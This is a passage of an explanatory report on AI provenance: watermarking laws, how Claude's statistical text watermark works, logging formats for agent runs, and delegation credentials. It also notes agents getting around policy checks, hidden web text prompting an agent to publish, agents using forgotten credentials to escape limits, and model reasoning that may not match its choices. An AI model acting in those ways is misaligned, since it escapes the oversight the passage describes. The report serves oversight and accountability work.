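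This last effect is a particular worry on platforms that label only some AI images, because an unlabelled fake might gain credibility in the same way. The experiments don't measure how large that gain would be. Participants also judged the posts in a survey, where people probably pay more attention than when they scroll through a feed.

### The privacy objection

The human rights group WITNESS supports transparency about AI but regards Content Credentials as a surveillance risk. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) quotes its report at length. In one scenario, a documentary filmmaker's editing software asks for her name and email address during installation and, by default, attaches them to every file she exports, using the identity extension to C2PA. She later films a confrontation between managers and workers and tries to send the clip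 anonymously to a press freedom group, but the file includes her name even though she used no AI.

The report also describes risks that remain when a file contains no name. Someone who collects a photographer's manifests over several months could combine the times, places and device numbers to reconstruct her movements. People who check a file may also leave a trace if their software contacts an online service. And a government could require journalists to register their identity before they publish signed content. C2PA's specification already allows compulsory identity statements, so it would not have to change.

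C2PA's core standard has identified software and devices instead of people since 2024, and its identity extension is optional. But this doesn't resolve the filmmaker's case, in which a software company chose the default. Young and colleagues think that identity belongs in a record only if a person or organisation deliberately includes it. California's law partly enforces this. It bars the detection tools that AI companies must provide from displaying personal provenance data, and generally bars the companies from collecting personal information from people who use the tools.

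Neither reply addresses governments that want people's names, but AI oversight seldom needs those names for images. An overseer who asks what generated the heat-pump chart needs the program's name and version. The company can keep the employee's name in its internal records.

### What the laws require

Laws on marking AI content now apply in the EU, California and China, with more duties to come:

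| Date | Duty |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | China: visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated content |
| 2 August 2026 | EU: marks from new AI systems, and labels on deepfakes and some text. California: marks from large AI companies |
| 2 December 2026 | EU: marks from older AI systems |
| 1 January 2027 | California: duties for large platforms and for sites that host AI generators |
| 2 February 2027 | EU code: signatories' arrangements for detecting watermarks must work together |
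| 1 January 2028 | California: new cameras and recorders must offer provenance data |

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, providers, who develop AI systems, must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, as far as this is technically feasible. Deployers, who use the systems, must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains why an amendment that took effect on 27 July gave older systems four extra months to comply.

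The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* sets out what providers should do and had about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026. Signatories can rely on the code's measures to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must convince national authorities that their own measures are adequate. Authorities can still investigate signatories, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

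The code generally requires both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because the Commission concluded that no single technique is good enough. This is close to what Microsoft proposed. Plain text can't carry metadata reliably, so simpler rules apply to it. Signatories must also offer detection tools, usually for free.

The Commission's guidelines of 20 July add exceptions and details. According to Faegre Drinker, grammar correction and translation count as editing and need no mark, but summaries and substantial rewrites need one. Output that stays within a closed business system can also be exempt. An AI agent that deals with people must disclose that it is an AI and whom it acts for, but requests between programs need no mark.

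In the heat-pump case, the provider of the report agent would have to mark the published text, and the chart firm would have to mark the chart if a model generated it. The heating company would have to label the text only if heat-pump sales count as a matter of public interest and nobody took editorial responsibility. Article 50 doesn't require a mark on the report agent's request to the chart agent, or a record of which page the 12% came from.

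California's AI Transparency Act requires more detail in the mark itself. According to Young and colleagues, the mark must include the provider's name, the system's version and the date of creation, so an overseer could learn which version drew the chart. Providers must also offer users a visible label and the public a free detector. These duties cover images, video and audio but not text. As far as technically feasible, the marks must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, but Young and colleagues doubt that any existing mark is either. From 2027, large platforms must preserve and show provenance data, and hosting sites may not knowingly offer generators that omit the marks.

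China has required labels on content that could mislead the public since 2023. More detailed measures, in force since September 2025, call for a visible label and hidden metadata containing the provider's name or code and a reference number. Platforms must check uploads for this metadata. They label a post as AI-generated if they find it, as possibly AI-generated if it is missing but the user declares that the post is AI-made, and as suspected AI-generated if they only detect signs of AI. These rules cover some of the cases that Indicator's five platforms missed, where a generator adds no mark or the mark is lost. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require a digital signature, so someone could copy or invent the metadata.

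### Watermarks in Claude's text

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the EU rules. The watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words and adds no hidden characters. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes it as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

A language model writes one word at a time and often has several good options. After "The weather today was cold and", it might find "overcast" and "grey" equally suitable. Normally a random number settles the choice. A simplified form of SynthID-Text works like this:

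1. The software draws two words at random, in line with the model's probabilities. It may draw the same word twice.
2. It uses a secret key and the preceding words to give each possible word a score of 0 or 1.
3. It writes the drawn word with the higher score, or either one if the scores are equal.

The scores change with the preceding words, so "grey" wins in some sentences and "overcast" in others. Someone who has the key can later compute the score of each word in a text. In text from a person or another model, the scores average about 0.5. In marked text the average is higher. With two equally likely words, the software draws the same word half the time, and its score then averages 0.5. The other half of the time it draws both, and the better score averages 0.75. The overall average is

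½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.75 = 0.625.

The detector has to distinguish this excess of 0.125 from luck. The average of n random scores typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.5/√n. For 25 words this is 0.1, almost as large as the excess, so luck could easily explain the result. For 400 words it is 0.025, a fifth of the excess, so luck is unlikely. The real method runs several rounds with more candidates, but it also needs enough text.

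A text watermark also requires that the model have several acceptable words to choose from. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is correct, so the watermarking key can't affect the choice. Exact facts and most computer code therefore carry less of the watermark. The sentence "Sales rose 12% last year" is far too short to test alone, and its figure comes from a web page, so the model couldn't choose it freely. The full market report might be long enough to test.

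A positive test would show only that Claude probably processed the text. It would not reveal the user, and Anthropic states that nobody can trace the mark to a person, organisation or conversation. This partly answers the privacy objection, but it also means the mark can't connect the report to the heating company's account. Files such as PNG images get a Content Credential instead, which also contains no user information.

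By early December 2026 the watermark also covered older models, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. It may be unreliable in some of them if a developer changes the settings for how randomly the model picks words. The detector is not public, but regulators, journalists, researchers and certain businesses can apply to use it. The customer who complained therefore probably could not test the disputed report, though a regulator could.

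Many users objected to the watermark. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reports concern about how others would interpret the mark, and notes that quoting Claude's text may carry it into the writer's own document. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) says a text may test positive after Claude has only proofread it, although Anthropic expects that in many cases a few corrections will be too little to detect. Masnick worries about people who use AI for help with a second language or because of a disability, since the test doesn't distinguish them from people who publish unedited AI text.

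Anthropic also marks more than the guidelines require. It watermarks translations, which the Commission exempted, and applies the mark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to the EU. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think*, legal scholar Edwards (2026) defends the company on this point. She argues that the law does not forbid extra marks, and that marks would be nearly useless if they were legal only on text written entirely by AI.

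Another objection is that people who want to hide their use of AI can remove the mark. The developer Guillaume Meyer released a tool that he says does this, and Anthropic concedes that a complete rewrite removes the mark. Young and colleagues regard all text watermarks as vulnerable to paraphrasing. Edwards does not think this puts Anthropic in breach of Article 50, which requires only what is technically feasible. But she expects ordinary users to leave the marks in place and unscrupulous ones to evade them, as happened with compulsory labels on spam.

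She is more concerned about what others will infer from the marks. A court might treat a watermark as proof of authorship, or a platform might treat it as a sign of deception and hide the post. She cites a British parliamentary briefing from earlier in 2026, which found that no major platform was yet filtering content by watermark.

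## Recording what AI agents do, 2023 to 2026

An overseer needs a record of the report agent's run to see which pages it opened, what it sent to the chart firm, and whether it asked anyone before it published. Claude's watermark and ChartDraw's manifest don't include these details, though they can show that AI systems helped make the market report and its chart. Developers keep records of runs mainly to find bugs, and since 2024 they have been working on shared formats. Researchers have also adapted PROV to record runs, and in 2026 several groups proposed records meant for auditors.

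### What ordinary logs miss

An ordinary log is a list of lines, each with a time and a message that a programmer chose:

```
10:02:13  GET association.example/sales  200
10:02:19  query ok, 48 rows
10:02:58  published report-17
```

The overseer learns from these lines that some program fetched a page, ran a query and published a report. She can't tell what the query was or what text the model received. If the server was running twenty agents at once, she also can't tell whether the three lines belong to the same run.

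Logs are least complete when a run does not go to plan. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. The log contains both actions but omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved a reworded version. An auditor would need those steps to distinguish a run that followed the policy from one that got around it. The researchers found that existing tools rarely record retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs between agents as separate steps.

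They also prove that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose the heating company lets an agent publish only after a person approves. If the log has no field for approvals, the rule is undecidable for every run, however many other events the log contains.

### OpenTelemetry's traces and spans

OpenTelemetry is an open standard, with free software libraries, for recording what programs do. Companies use it to monitor websites and cloud services, where one customer's click may set off work in dozens of programs. It records each operation as a span, which has a start time, an end time, a status and attributes, which are named values such as the address of a page. A span can have a parent span, meaning that its operation ran inside the parent's. All the spans from one request form a trace.

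Attributes are useful for comparison only if everyone names them alike. In 2024 an OpenTelemetry working group began to define names for generative AI, most of which start with `gen_ai`. The conventions cover calling a model, running a tool and invoking an agent. In simplified form, and without the model calls in which the agent chose its next step, a trace of the market report might be:

```
invoke_agent report-agent              48.2 s
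  execute_tool fetch_page               0.8 s
  execute_tool fetch_page               1.1 s
  execute_tool query_sales              0.3 s
  invoke_agent chart-agent              9.6 s
  chat model-x                         21.4 s
    gen_ai.request.model         model-x
    gen_ai.usage.input_tokens    6210
    gen_ai.usage.output_tokens   840
  execute_tool publish                  0.5 s
```

Tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and companies count them because they pay by the token.

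The format also helps join two firms' logs. The report agent's software can send the trace's identifier to the chart firm with its request, in a header that W3C standardized in 2020. If the chart firm's software reuses the identifier, both firms' spans belong to one trace.

The conventions make recording prompts and responses in the spans optional, because the text can be long and may contain personal data. Without that text, the overseer can see that the model read 6,210 tokens but not what they were. The parent links show that fetching the page and calling the model both happened inside the report agent's run, but nothing in the trace connects the page's text to the report's text.

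The conventions were also still under development in 2025. That year the attribute for the company providing the model changed from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for the old name would miss newer records.

### PROV-AGENT

Traces don't connect data to results, and scientists who let AI agents steer experiments need that connection. If a model makes a bad choice halfway through, they want to find everything that depended on it. In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) criticized agent software for storing prompts and responses separately from the rest of the experiment's record. The group, from the US national laboratories at Oak Ridge and Argonne, extended PROV so that one graph could hold both.

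| PROV's type | What PROV-AGENT adds |
|---|---|
| Activity | Workflows and their tasks, tool executions, model invocations |
| Entity | Prompts, responses, the model and its settings, scientific data, data about the computers used |
| Agent | AI agents |

The additions use PROV's existing relations. A model invocation `used` a prompt and a model, and the response `wasGeneratedBy` the invocation and `wasAttributedTo` the AI agent. A tool execution `wasInformedBy` the invocations it relied on. The terms for tools come from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 as a standard way to connect models to tools and data.

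Flowcept, an open-source program from Oak Ridge, records all this while the agent works:

1. When the server that offers the tools starts, Flowcept creates an entry for the agent.
2. The programmer adds one line, called a decorator, above the code of each tool. From then on, Flowcept records the tool's inputs and outputs whenever it runs.
3. The programmer also puts a wrapper around the object through which the tool calls a model. The wrapper stores the prompt, the response, the model's name and its settings.
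4. Flowcept links the tool execution to the model invocation and sends the records to a central database.

Flowcept's *Data Schemas* describes a simpler structure in the database, which has only two kinds of record, one for workflows and one for tasks. Prompts, data and agents are stored as fields in these records, and shared identifiers preserve the links.

Flowcept records a tool's use only if the programmer has added the decorator to that tool, so the overseer would have no sign that a tool without it had run. The software described in the paper stored only the agent's name and identifier, although the format has room for version details, so she could not have learned which version of the agent's code was running.

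### The test at Oak Ridge

Souza and colleagues tried the format on a planned system for printing metal parts. Sensors measure each layer as the printer lays it down. A supercomputer predicts what would happen to the next layer under several settings, and a program scores the results. An AI agent prompts GPT-4o, an OpenAI model running in the cloud, to choose among the settings. Each choice feeds into the next, so an error on layer 2 could affect the thousands of layers above it.

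The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished, so the researchers used a workflow that imitated the real one across the same three settings of laboratory equipment, supercomputer and cloud. They then showed how to answer five queries:

- Where did a decision come from, back to the original sensor data?
- What options and scores did the agent have for layer 2, and what reasoning did the model give?
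- What were the prompt and response behind a surprising decision?
- How did one decision affect later ones?
- Where did faulty data originate, and where did they spread?

The demonstration shows that the format can express these facts and that software can retrieve them. The researchers did not report how much the recording slowed the workflow, how much storage it took, or how often the queries gave correct answers. Queries that trace an error's effects can also overstate them in this workflow, because every decision uses the previous one. A search forward from a mistake on layer 2 returns all the later layers, including any that the mistake did not affect.

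### The market report in both formats

Part of a PROV-AGENT record of the market report might look like this in PROV-N, assuming that a tool called `write` gives the model its sources and saves the text:

```
 1  used(write, page-1)
 2  used(write, page-2)
 3  used(write, sales-table)
 4  wasInformedBy(write, model-call-7)
 5  used(model-call-7, prompt-7)
 6  used(model-call-7, model-x)
 7  wasGeneratedBy(response-7, model-call-7)
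 8  wasAttributedTo(response-7, report-agent)
 9  wasGeneratedBy(report-17, write)
10  used(publish, report-17)
```

The overseer would get different answers from this record and from the OpenTelemetry trace:

| Question | OpenTelemetry trace | PROV-AGENT record |
|---|---|---|
| Which steps failed or took longest? | Yes | Yes, for tools with the decorator |
| What text did the model receive? | Only if the developer chose to record it | Yes, in `prompt-7` |
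| Which reports used the association's page? | Only by searching the contents of spans | Yes, by following `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` |
| What did the chart firm's agent do? | Yes, if both firms share the trace identifier | Only if the firm keeps a similar record with matching names |
| Which page did the 12% come from? | No | No, but the prompt shows which pages contained it |
| Did the user authorise publication? | No | No |

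If the association corrects its page, an answer to the third question would let the company find and check every report that used the old version. With the trace alone, someone would have to search the stored text of thousands of runs, if the company had kept that text.

A company can keep both records, since Flowcept and OpenTelemetry can run in the same program. Neither record is enough to answer the last two questions. The user's permission is covered by the schemes that prove who authorised an agent. The source of the 12% is harder to establish because it depends on what happened inside the model.

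### Links that software observes and links that people infer

*From Agent Traces to Trust*, the June 2026 survey that suggested "candidate" links between sources and claims, separates nine relations that a record of an agent's run might contain. Wang and colleagues took three of them from PROV, strengthened four and added two:

| Relation | Meaning | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A step took something in | The software logs it |
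| Generate | A step produced something | The software logs it |
| Derive | One text or dataset is a transformation of another | Compare the two |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one | Logged if the store numbers its versions |
| Trigger | Something caused a step to happen | Logged if the software starts the step automatically, otherwise by rerunning |
| Depend-on | Something shaped how a step went | Change or remove it and run the agent again |
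| Invalidate | A stored item is no longer fit to rely on | Compare contents, dates and authority |
| Support | A source gives good grounds for a claim | Read both |
| Contradict | Two contents conflict | Read both |

Depend-on is stronger than PROV's `used` because it means the writing step would have gone differently without the association's page. Invalidate also differs from PROV's term, which marks the end of an entity's existence. An agent's stored note of last year's prices may still exist after the prices change, and the record should show that nobody should rely on it. Support and Contradict have no equivalent in PROV.

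Each link in a record also has an origin. Wang and colleagues call a link instrumented if the software around the agent recorded it, inferred if a person or a model judged it later, and declared if the agent reported it. The record that the agent fetched the association's page is instrumented. An auditor's finding that the 12% depended on that page is inferred. The report's citation of the page as its source is declared.

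A model's written reasoning also counts as declared, because the model produces that text and it may not match the computation behind its choice. Proposals such as *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) would store an agent's reasoning as structured data while it works, which could help a company find patterns across thousands of runs. But if the report agent wrote that it preferred the newspaper's figures, the overseer would know only that it wrote this, not whether that preference led to its choice.

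Instrumented records need some care as well, since much of what they contain is also a report. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, point out that a trace may record an agent's command to run a script without showing that the script ran. The operating system's own records show which programs ran and which files changed, but not which agent was responsible. ExecWeave collects both kinds of record and tries to match them. It looks for programs that started within a short time after the command, three seconds by default, and fit its description. If K is the set of programs that fit, the rule is

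match = r if K contains only r, and no match otherwise.

If two chart scripts start within the three seconds, ExecWeave records no link, because a link to the wrong agent could be worse than none. Even a single match counts as inferred. Tests confirmed that the program made no link when several candidates fitted, but it made a false link when it missed the right program and one similar program remained. Its portable version takes periodic snapshots, so it can miss a program that runs for a fraction of a second.

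An overseer usually has to rerun an agent to find out what caused an action, such as whether hidden text on the newspaper's page prompted the agent to publish. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system called AttriGuard that replays runs under changed conditions to judge whether a tool call came from the user's request or from untrusted content. Agent libOS itself is a platform for running agents that records only explicit links between steps and does not infer causes. A replay gives stronger evidence about causes, but one rerun proves little because the same model can answer differently each time.

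### Gaps in the research

Wang and colleagues started from 15 well-known works and followed citations to reach 71, 24 of them from 2026. They found three gaps. Few systems combine detailed provenance with several uses, such as checking claims, finding faults and blocking unsafe actions. None of the benchmarks they catalogued tests the complete chain of provenance. Descriptions of existing systems also include little about protecting traces from alteration, so trust in a trace depends on trust in the company that holds it.

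The researchers chose and classified the works without an independent second reviewer, and they warn that a system missing from their tables may still exist. However, a broader survey of agents that keep memories over long periods had similar results. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that 153 of 435 works dealt with provenance, mostly through static logs that don't record what came from what. If the report agent had saved the 12% figure in its memory and reused it in three later reports, the company would need a record of what came from that figure to find and correct all three.

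### Proposals for auditors

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that companies record people's decisions alongside technical events. In one of its scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable. Investigators need to know which version of the model was live, what instructions it had and who approved its release. Companies often leave these facts scattered across emails and configuration files.

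Their audit trail puts them in one log, with special entries for approvals, for waivers of normal rules, and for formal statements, such as that the company holds a licence for its data. The heating company's trail might contain:

```
{ "event_type": "Approval",
  "actor": "head-of-marketing",
  "deployment_id": "report-agent-4",
  "details": { "scope": "drafts only" },
  "prev_hash": "77ab...", "curr_hash": "c20f..." }
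```

The overseer would learn from this entry that the company had approved the agent only for drafts, a fact that neither the trace nor the PROV-AGENT record contains. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, which helps expose later changes. A firm that wants to keep its log private can give others a signed reference to an entry and a few harmless details.

Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small program to show that this is practical. They say adding it takes modest effort, but they did not measure how much it slows a system. Nian and colleagues object that the trail follows a model through training and release but has no events for an agent's tool calls, retries or handoffs.

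One proposal sets five conditions for auditing an AI agent. The auditor must be able to establish what happened, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is intact. The supporting measurements come from Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record of the decision. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its records usually identify the program that made a call, but not the full chain of people and agents behind it.

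One method for cases where logs are missing hides a different statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words, much as Claude's watermark does. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. When the testers removed every agent identifier, its agent-level attribution accuracy was only 22% to 24%, although other methods reached at most 4%.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want to calculate how much each party contributed to a harm. They define a party's contribution as

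κ = P(harm in this run) − P(harm in the same run without the party's part in it).

Suppose the company reran the report agent and got a wrong figure in 90 of 100 runs with the association's page and 15 of 100 without it. The association's contribution would be 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. The researchers would hold the association responsible only if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. They argue that companies must prepare for such calculations when they design a system, when they build its logging, when they deploy it, and as its effects on users accumulate.

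Their experiments address a narrower problem, which is predicting partway through a run whether it will fail. The researchers trained monitors on records from four agent benchmarks, and all the trained monitors did better than chance. In web-browsing tasks, for instance, one monitor gave a badly aimed search query a failure risk of 0.51, typically a quarter of the way into the run. The researchers attribute such queries to the developer of the search tool, who should have set its limits. The monitor's output doesn't support that attribution, because it only predicts failure, while κ requires comparing runs with and without the developer's contribution.

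Governments and scientists have begun to ask for such records too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on decisions. Software can log most of these directly, but the influence of retrieved information must be inferred, so a log can contain only someone's estimate of it or the model's own account.

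### What recording costs

The measured delays vary widely with what the software records:

| System | What it records | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Tool calls, after checking them | 8.3 ms per call (median), 23.1 ms for the slowest 1% or longer |
| Proof of Execution | Authorisation and history of each step | About 2.7 ms on a minimal task, 4.4% on batches |
| ExecWeave, portable version | Programs, files and network connections | 62% to 409% more running time |
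| PROV-AGENT and the audit trail | Prompts and tool calls, or releases and approvals | Not measured |

A model call typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds, so Aegis adds less than 1% to that time. The figures for Proof of Execution come from tests of an early prototype on a single machine (Rhodes and Kang, 2026). ExecWeave's much larger slowdown comes from tests that mostly read and wrote files. An agent that spends its time waiting for a model would probably slow down less, but nobody has shown by how much.

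Storage can grow faster than people expect. An agent usually sends the model the whole conversation again at every call. If each of n steps adds c characters, a log that stores every prompt in full holds

c + 2c + ... + nc = c × n(n + 1)/2

characters. With 100 steps of 5,000 characters each, this comes to about 25 million characters, although only 500,000 are new. A program can avoid most of the repetition by storing each message once under its hash and listing the hashes for each call.

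Ojewale and colleagues expect busy systems to produce millions of entries. Their example program keeps entries in a plain text file and offers simple filters for searching them. Neither they nor Souza and colleagues report how long a search takes. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) describes a system that lets scientists question a provenance database in ordinary language through an AI model. The system gives the model a summary of how the data are organised instead of the raw records. On supercomputers, the system runs on a separate machine to avoid slowing the experiment.

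A detailed log is also a security risk. Wong and Chen warn that it can contain passwords, source code and private files. For agent frameworks, ExecWeave therefore stores only metadata by default. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging hashes and shortened versions, with a pointer to a fuller record that few people can open. The overseer of the market report would need that fuller record to check whether the page's 12% referred to Germany. The company has to store the prompts securely for at least as long as customers may complain, and in this case the complaint came after two months.

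Even a complete log leaves the agent's behaviour partly unexplained. Ojewale and colleagues write that audit trails offer "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation". Otsuka and colleagues similarly point out that a record of how an agent was built does not show why it acts as it does. The log could prove that the model received the words "in Germany" and left them out, which is enough to correct the report and clear the association of blame. To prevent the error from recurring, the company would have to test the agent on similar pages.

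### Which formats developers use

Commercial tools for monitoring agents mostly record traces made of nested steps, according to Wong and Chen's September 2026 comparison of product documentation. Phoenix and AgentOps build on OpenTelemetry, and LangSmith accepts its data. The documentation for Langfuse and W&B Weave describes each product's own kind of nested record. Phoenix also uses OpenInference, a separate set of names for AI attributes, so tools that share OpenTelemetry's structure may still label the same fact differently. Wong and Chen mention PROV only as background, not as a format used by any of the five products. None of the products had a documented way to observe programs and files independently of what the agent's software reported.

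The comparison covers only what the tools support, so it does not measure how many developers use each format or turn on prompt recording. Still, OpenTelemetry has an obvious advantage because many companies already use it for their websites, and it helps developers with everyday problems such as slow responses and high bills. PROV-AGENT is most useful when someone later needs to trace what depended on what. Its published use so far is in scientific computing, where PROV was already established.

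Formats for auditors are less developed. *NovaFabric* (2026), which presents a recorder for agent runs, describes research on agent observability and accountability as mostly at the proposal stage. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented deployments can reliably trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person allowed, and let the person challenge it afterwards.

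### The EU's logging duty

Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and follow how it operates. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

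The Act does not name a format, and it lists what each entry must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. A company could comply by using OpenTelemetry, PROV or a format of its own, so a regulator might have to learn a new one for each investigation. The standards body ISO has been drafting a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, that could reduce the variety.

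These duties were due to apply from August 2026. A few days before then, an amendment postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The heating company's report agent would not be high-risk in either category, so the Act would not require the company to log the agent's steps even after those dates.

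## Identifying AI agents and proving who authorised them, 2024 to 2026

The report agent's trace shows that it published the market report, but not whether the user had allowed it to. If the user gives the agent her own password, the publishing system logs everything the agent does under her name, so its records don't even show that an agent was involved. In comments to NIST in March, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a common standard for logging in to websites, called this sharing of credentials the most pressing threat from agents.

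Since 2024, researchers and standards bodies have proposed ways to give agents their own credentials and to attach proof of the user's permission. A company can build much of this from login standards it already uses. Schemes for passing permission through several companies are mostly drafts and prototypes.

### Model, configuration, instance and authority

People use "the agent's identity" for four different things, which Otsuka and colleagues separate:

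| What a credential identifies | In the heat-pump case | Typical evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | `model-x` | A hash of its weights, the numbers it learned in training | What instructions it received |
| Configuration | The report agent's standing instructions and tools | A hash of the instructions | Whether text on a web page led it to ignore them |
| Running instance | The process on the company's server on 2 March | A short-lived certificate | What the process will do next |
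| Authority | The user's permission to write a report | A signed grant or token | Whether the program using it is the intended one |

One model can serve thousands of differently configured agents, and one configuration can run as thousands of instances at once, each for a different user. Evidence about one level is therefore weak evidence about the others. For example, if the company rewrites the report agent's instructions, the model's hash stays the same and the server's certificate remains valid.

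Evidence about the model is the hardest for an outsider to get. Developers publish model cards, which describe a model's training and test results, but a card does not prove that a given server is running that model.

Existing login standards don't always keep these levels apart. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a discussion at the IETF's November 2026 meeting about the identifiers that programs use under OAuth, the main standard for granting programs access to online accounts. OAuth's developers have not always been clear about whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. The difference matters when an agent starts a second agent to do part of its task, because both may run the same software with different permissions.

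### Agent IDs and authenticated delegation

Chan, Kolt and colleagues made an early proposal in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). They compared AI systems to aircraft, where a serial number identifies one particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about others of the same type. Their IDs would identify instances, such as a single chat session, and anyone dealing with an instance could look up information about it. The chart agent's entry might be:

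```
id            chart-agent/session-8812
software      chart-agent 2.1
deployer      chart firm
safety tests  (a list of certificates)
report to     incidents@chartfirm.example
```

The overseer would learn from this entry whom to question about the chart, and anyone who noticed the agent malfunctioning would know whom to ask to shut it down. Chan and colleagues thought IDs were most justified for AI systems that can have a large effect, for instance by moving money or contacting people. But anyone can copy an ID into a message, so a service also needs a signature or other proof that the message came from that session.

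An ID of this kind doesn't show what the user allowed. South, Marro and colleagues addressed that in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They extended OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "Sign in with Google" buttons, with three tokens (pieces of data, usually signed, that a program presents to a service). The first identifies the user, the second identifies the agent, and the third, a delegation token, refers to both and states what the user permits the agent to do.

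Users rarely express permission in a form that a server can check. "Write me a market report on heat pumps" leaves open whether the agent may publish the report. South and colleagues proposed that software translate such instructions into precise access rules that people can inspect. If the rules allowed publishing and the user approved them without reading them, the agent could publish the report and pass every later check, even though the user never meant to allow it.

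### A delegation chain for the market report

Suppose the user wanted only a draft. The delegation chain, the sequence of grants by which her authority reaches the two agents, might then be:

| Who holds the permission | Permitted actions | Expires on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| User | Read all sales data, edit customer records, make charts, save drafts, publish | No |
| Report agent, from the user | Read European heat-pump sales, make charts, save a draft | 12:00 |
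| Chart agent, from the report agent | Read the sales table, make one chart | 11:00 |

The permissions must never widen along the chain. If S₀ is the set of actions open to the user, S₁ the report agent's and S₂ the chart agent's, then

S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀,

where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. A grant should also expire no later than the one it depends on.

The overseer could answer two of her questions from this chain. The user had not authorised publication. The chart agent could read only one table in the database, and the report agent had granted that access. If the report appeared on the website anyway, either the publishing system did not check the agent's permission or the agent used another credential. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, warns that an agent may find forgotten credentials and use them to get around its limits.

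The company can set limits as well. Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties to an agent's action in five layers: the user, the operator that configures the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the tools. An operator can forbid something that the user requests, so

permitted actions = what the user granted ∩ what the company allows,

where ∩ keeps only the actions that are in both sets. In one possible version of the audit trail, the head of marketing had approved the report agent for drafts only. The agent would then have had no authority to publish even if the user had asked it to.

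A program can't check the narrowing by comparing words. To confirm that "read the sales table" falls within "read European heat-pump sales", it needs information about what the table contains.

### The chain as verifiable credentials

With verifiable credentials, each party that passes on authority signs a credential about the next one. DIDs name the parties and lead to their public keys. Here is a simplified version:

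```
grant-1
  issuer      did:web:heating.example:user-4
  subject     did:web:heating.example:report-agent
  permitted   read-heat-pump-sales, make-charts, save-draft
  expires     2026-03-02 12:00
  signature   (made with the user's key)

grant-2
  issuer      did:web:heating.example:report-agent
  subject     did:web:chartfirm.example:chart-agent
  parent      grant-1, hash 6b1f...
  permitted   read-sales-table, make-one-chart
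  expires     2026-03-02 11:00
  signature   (made with the report agent's key)
```

When the chart agent requests the table, it sends both grants to the company's data server, which does the following:

1. It has the chart agent sign a random value with the key in its DID document, so that a thief can't use copied grants.
2. It checks the signature on grant-2 with the report agent's public key.
3. It hashes grant-1, compares the result with the hash in grant-2, and checks the user's signature.
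4. It confirms that grant-2 permits nothing beyond grant-1, that neither has expired, and that nobody has revoked either of them.
5. It confirms from the company's own records that the user was entitled to read the sales data.

The party that makes each grant signs it, so the overseer can later verify the chain from stored copies of the grants and keys. The signature on grant-1 is good evidence of the user's consent only if she controlled the key. If the report agent's software could sign for her, the agent could have granted itself permission.

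W3C's data model provides a general format for these grants, but it has no standard terms for permissions such as `make-charts` and no rule that permissions must narrow. The two firms would have to agree on the terms and the rule themselves.

### The chain as OAuth tokens and workload identities

With OAuth, a person can let a scheduling app read her calendar without giving it her password. She signs in to the calendar company's authorization server and approves the request. The server gives the app an access token, which lists the kinds of access she approved, and the app presents the token whenever it reads the calendar.

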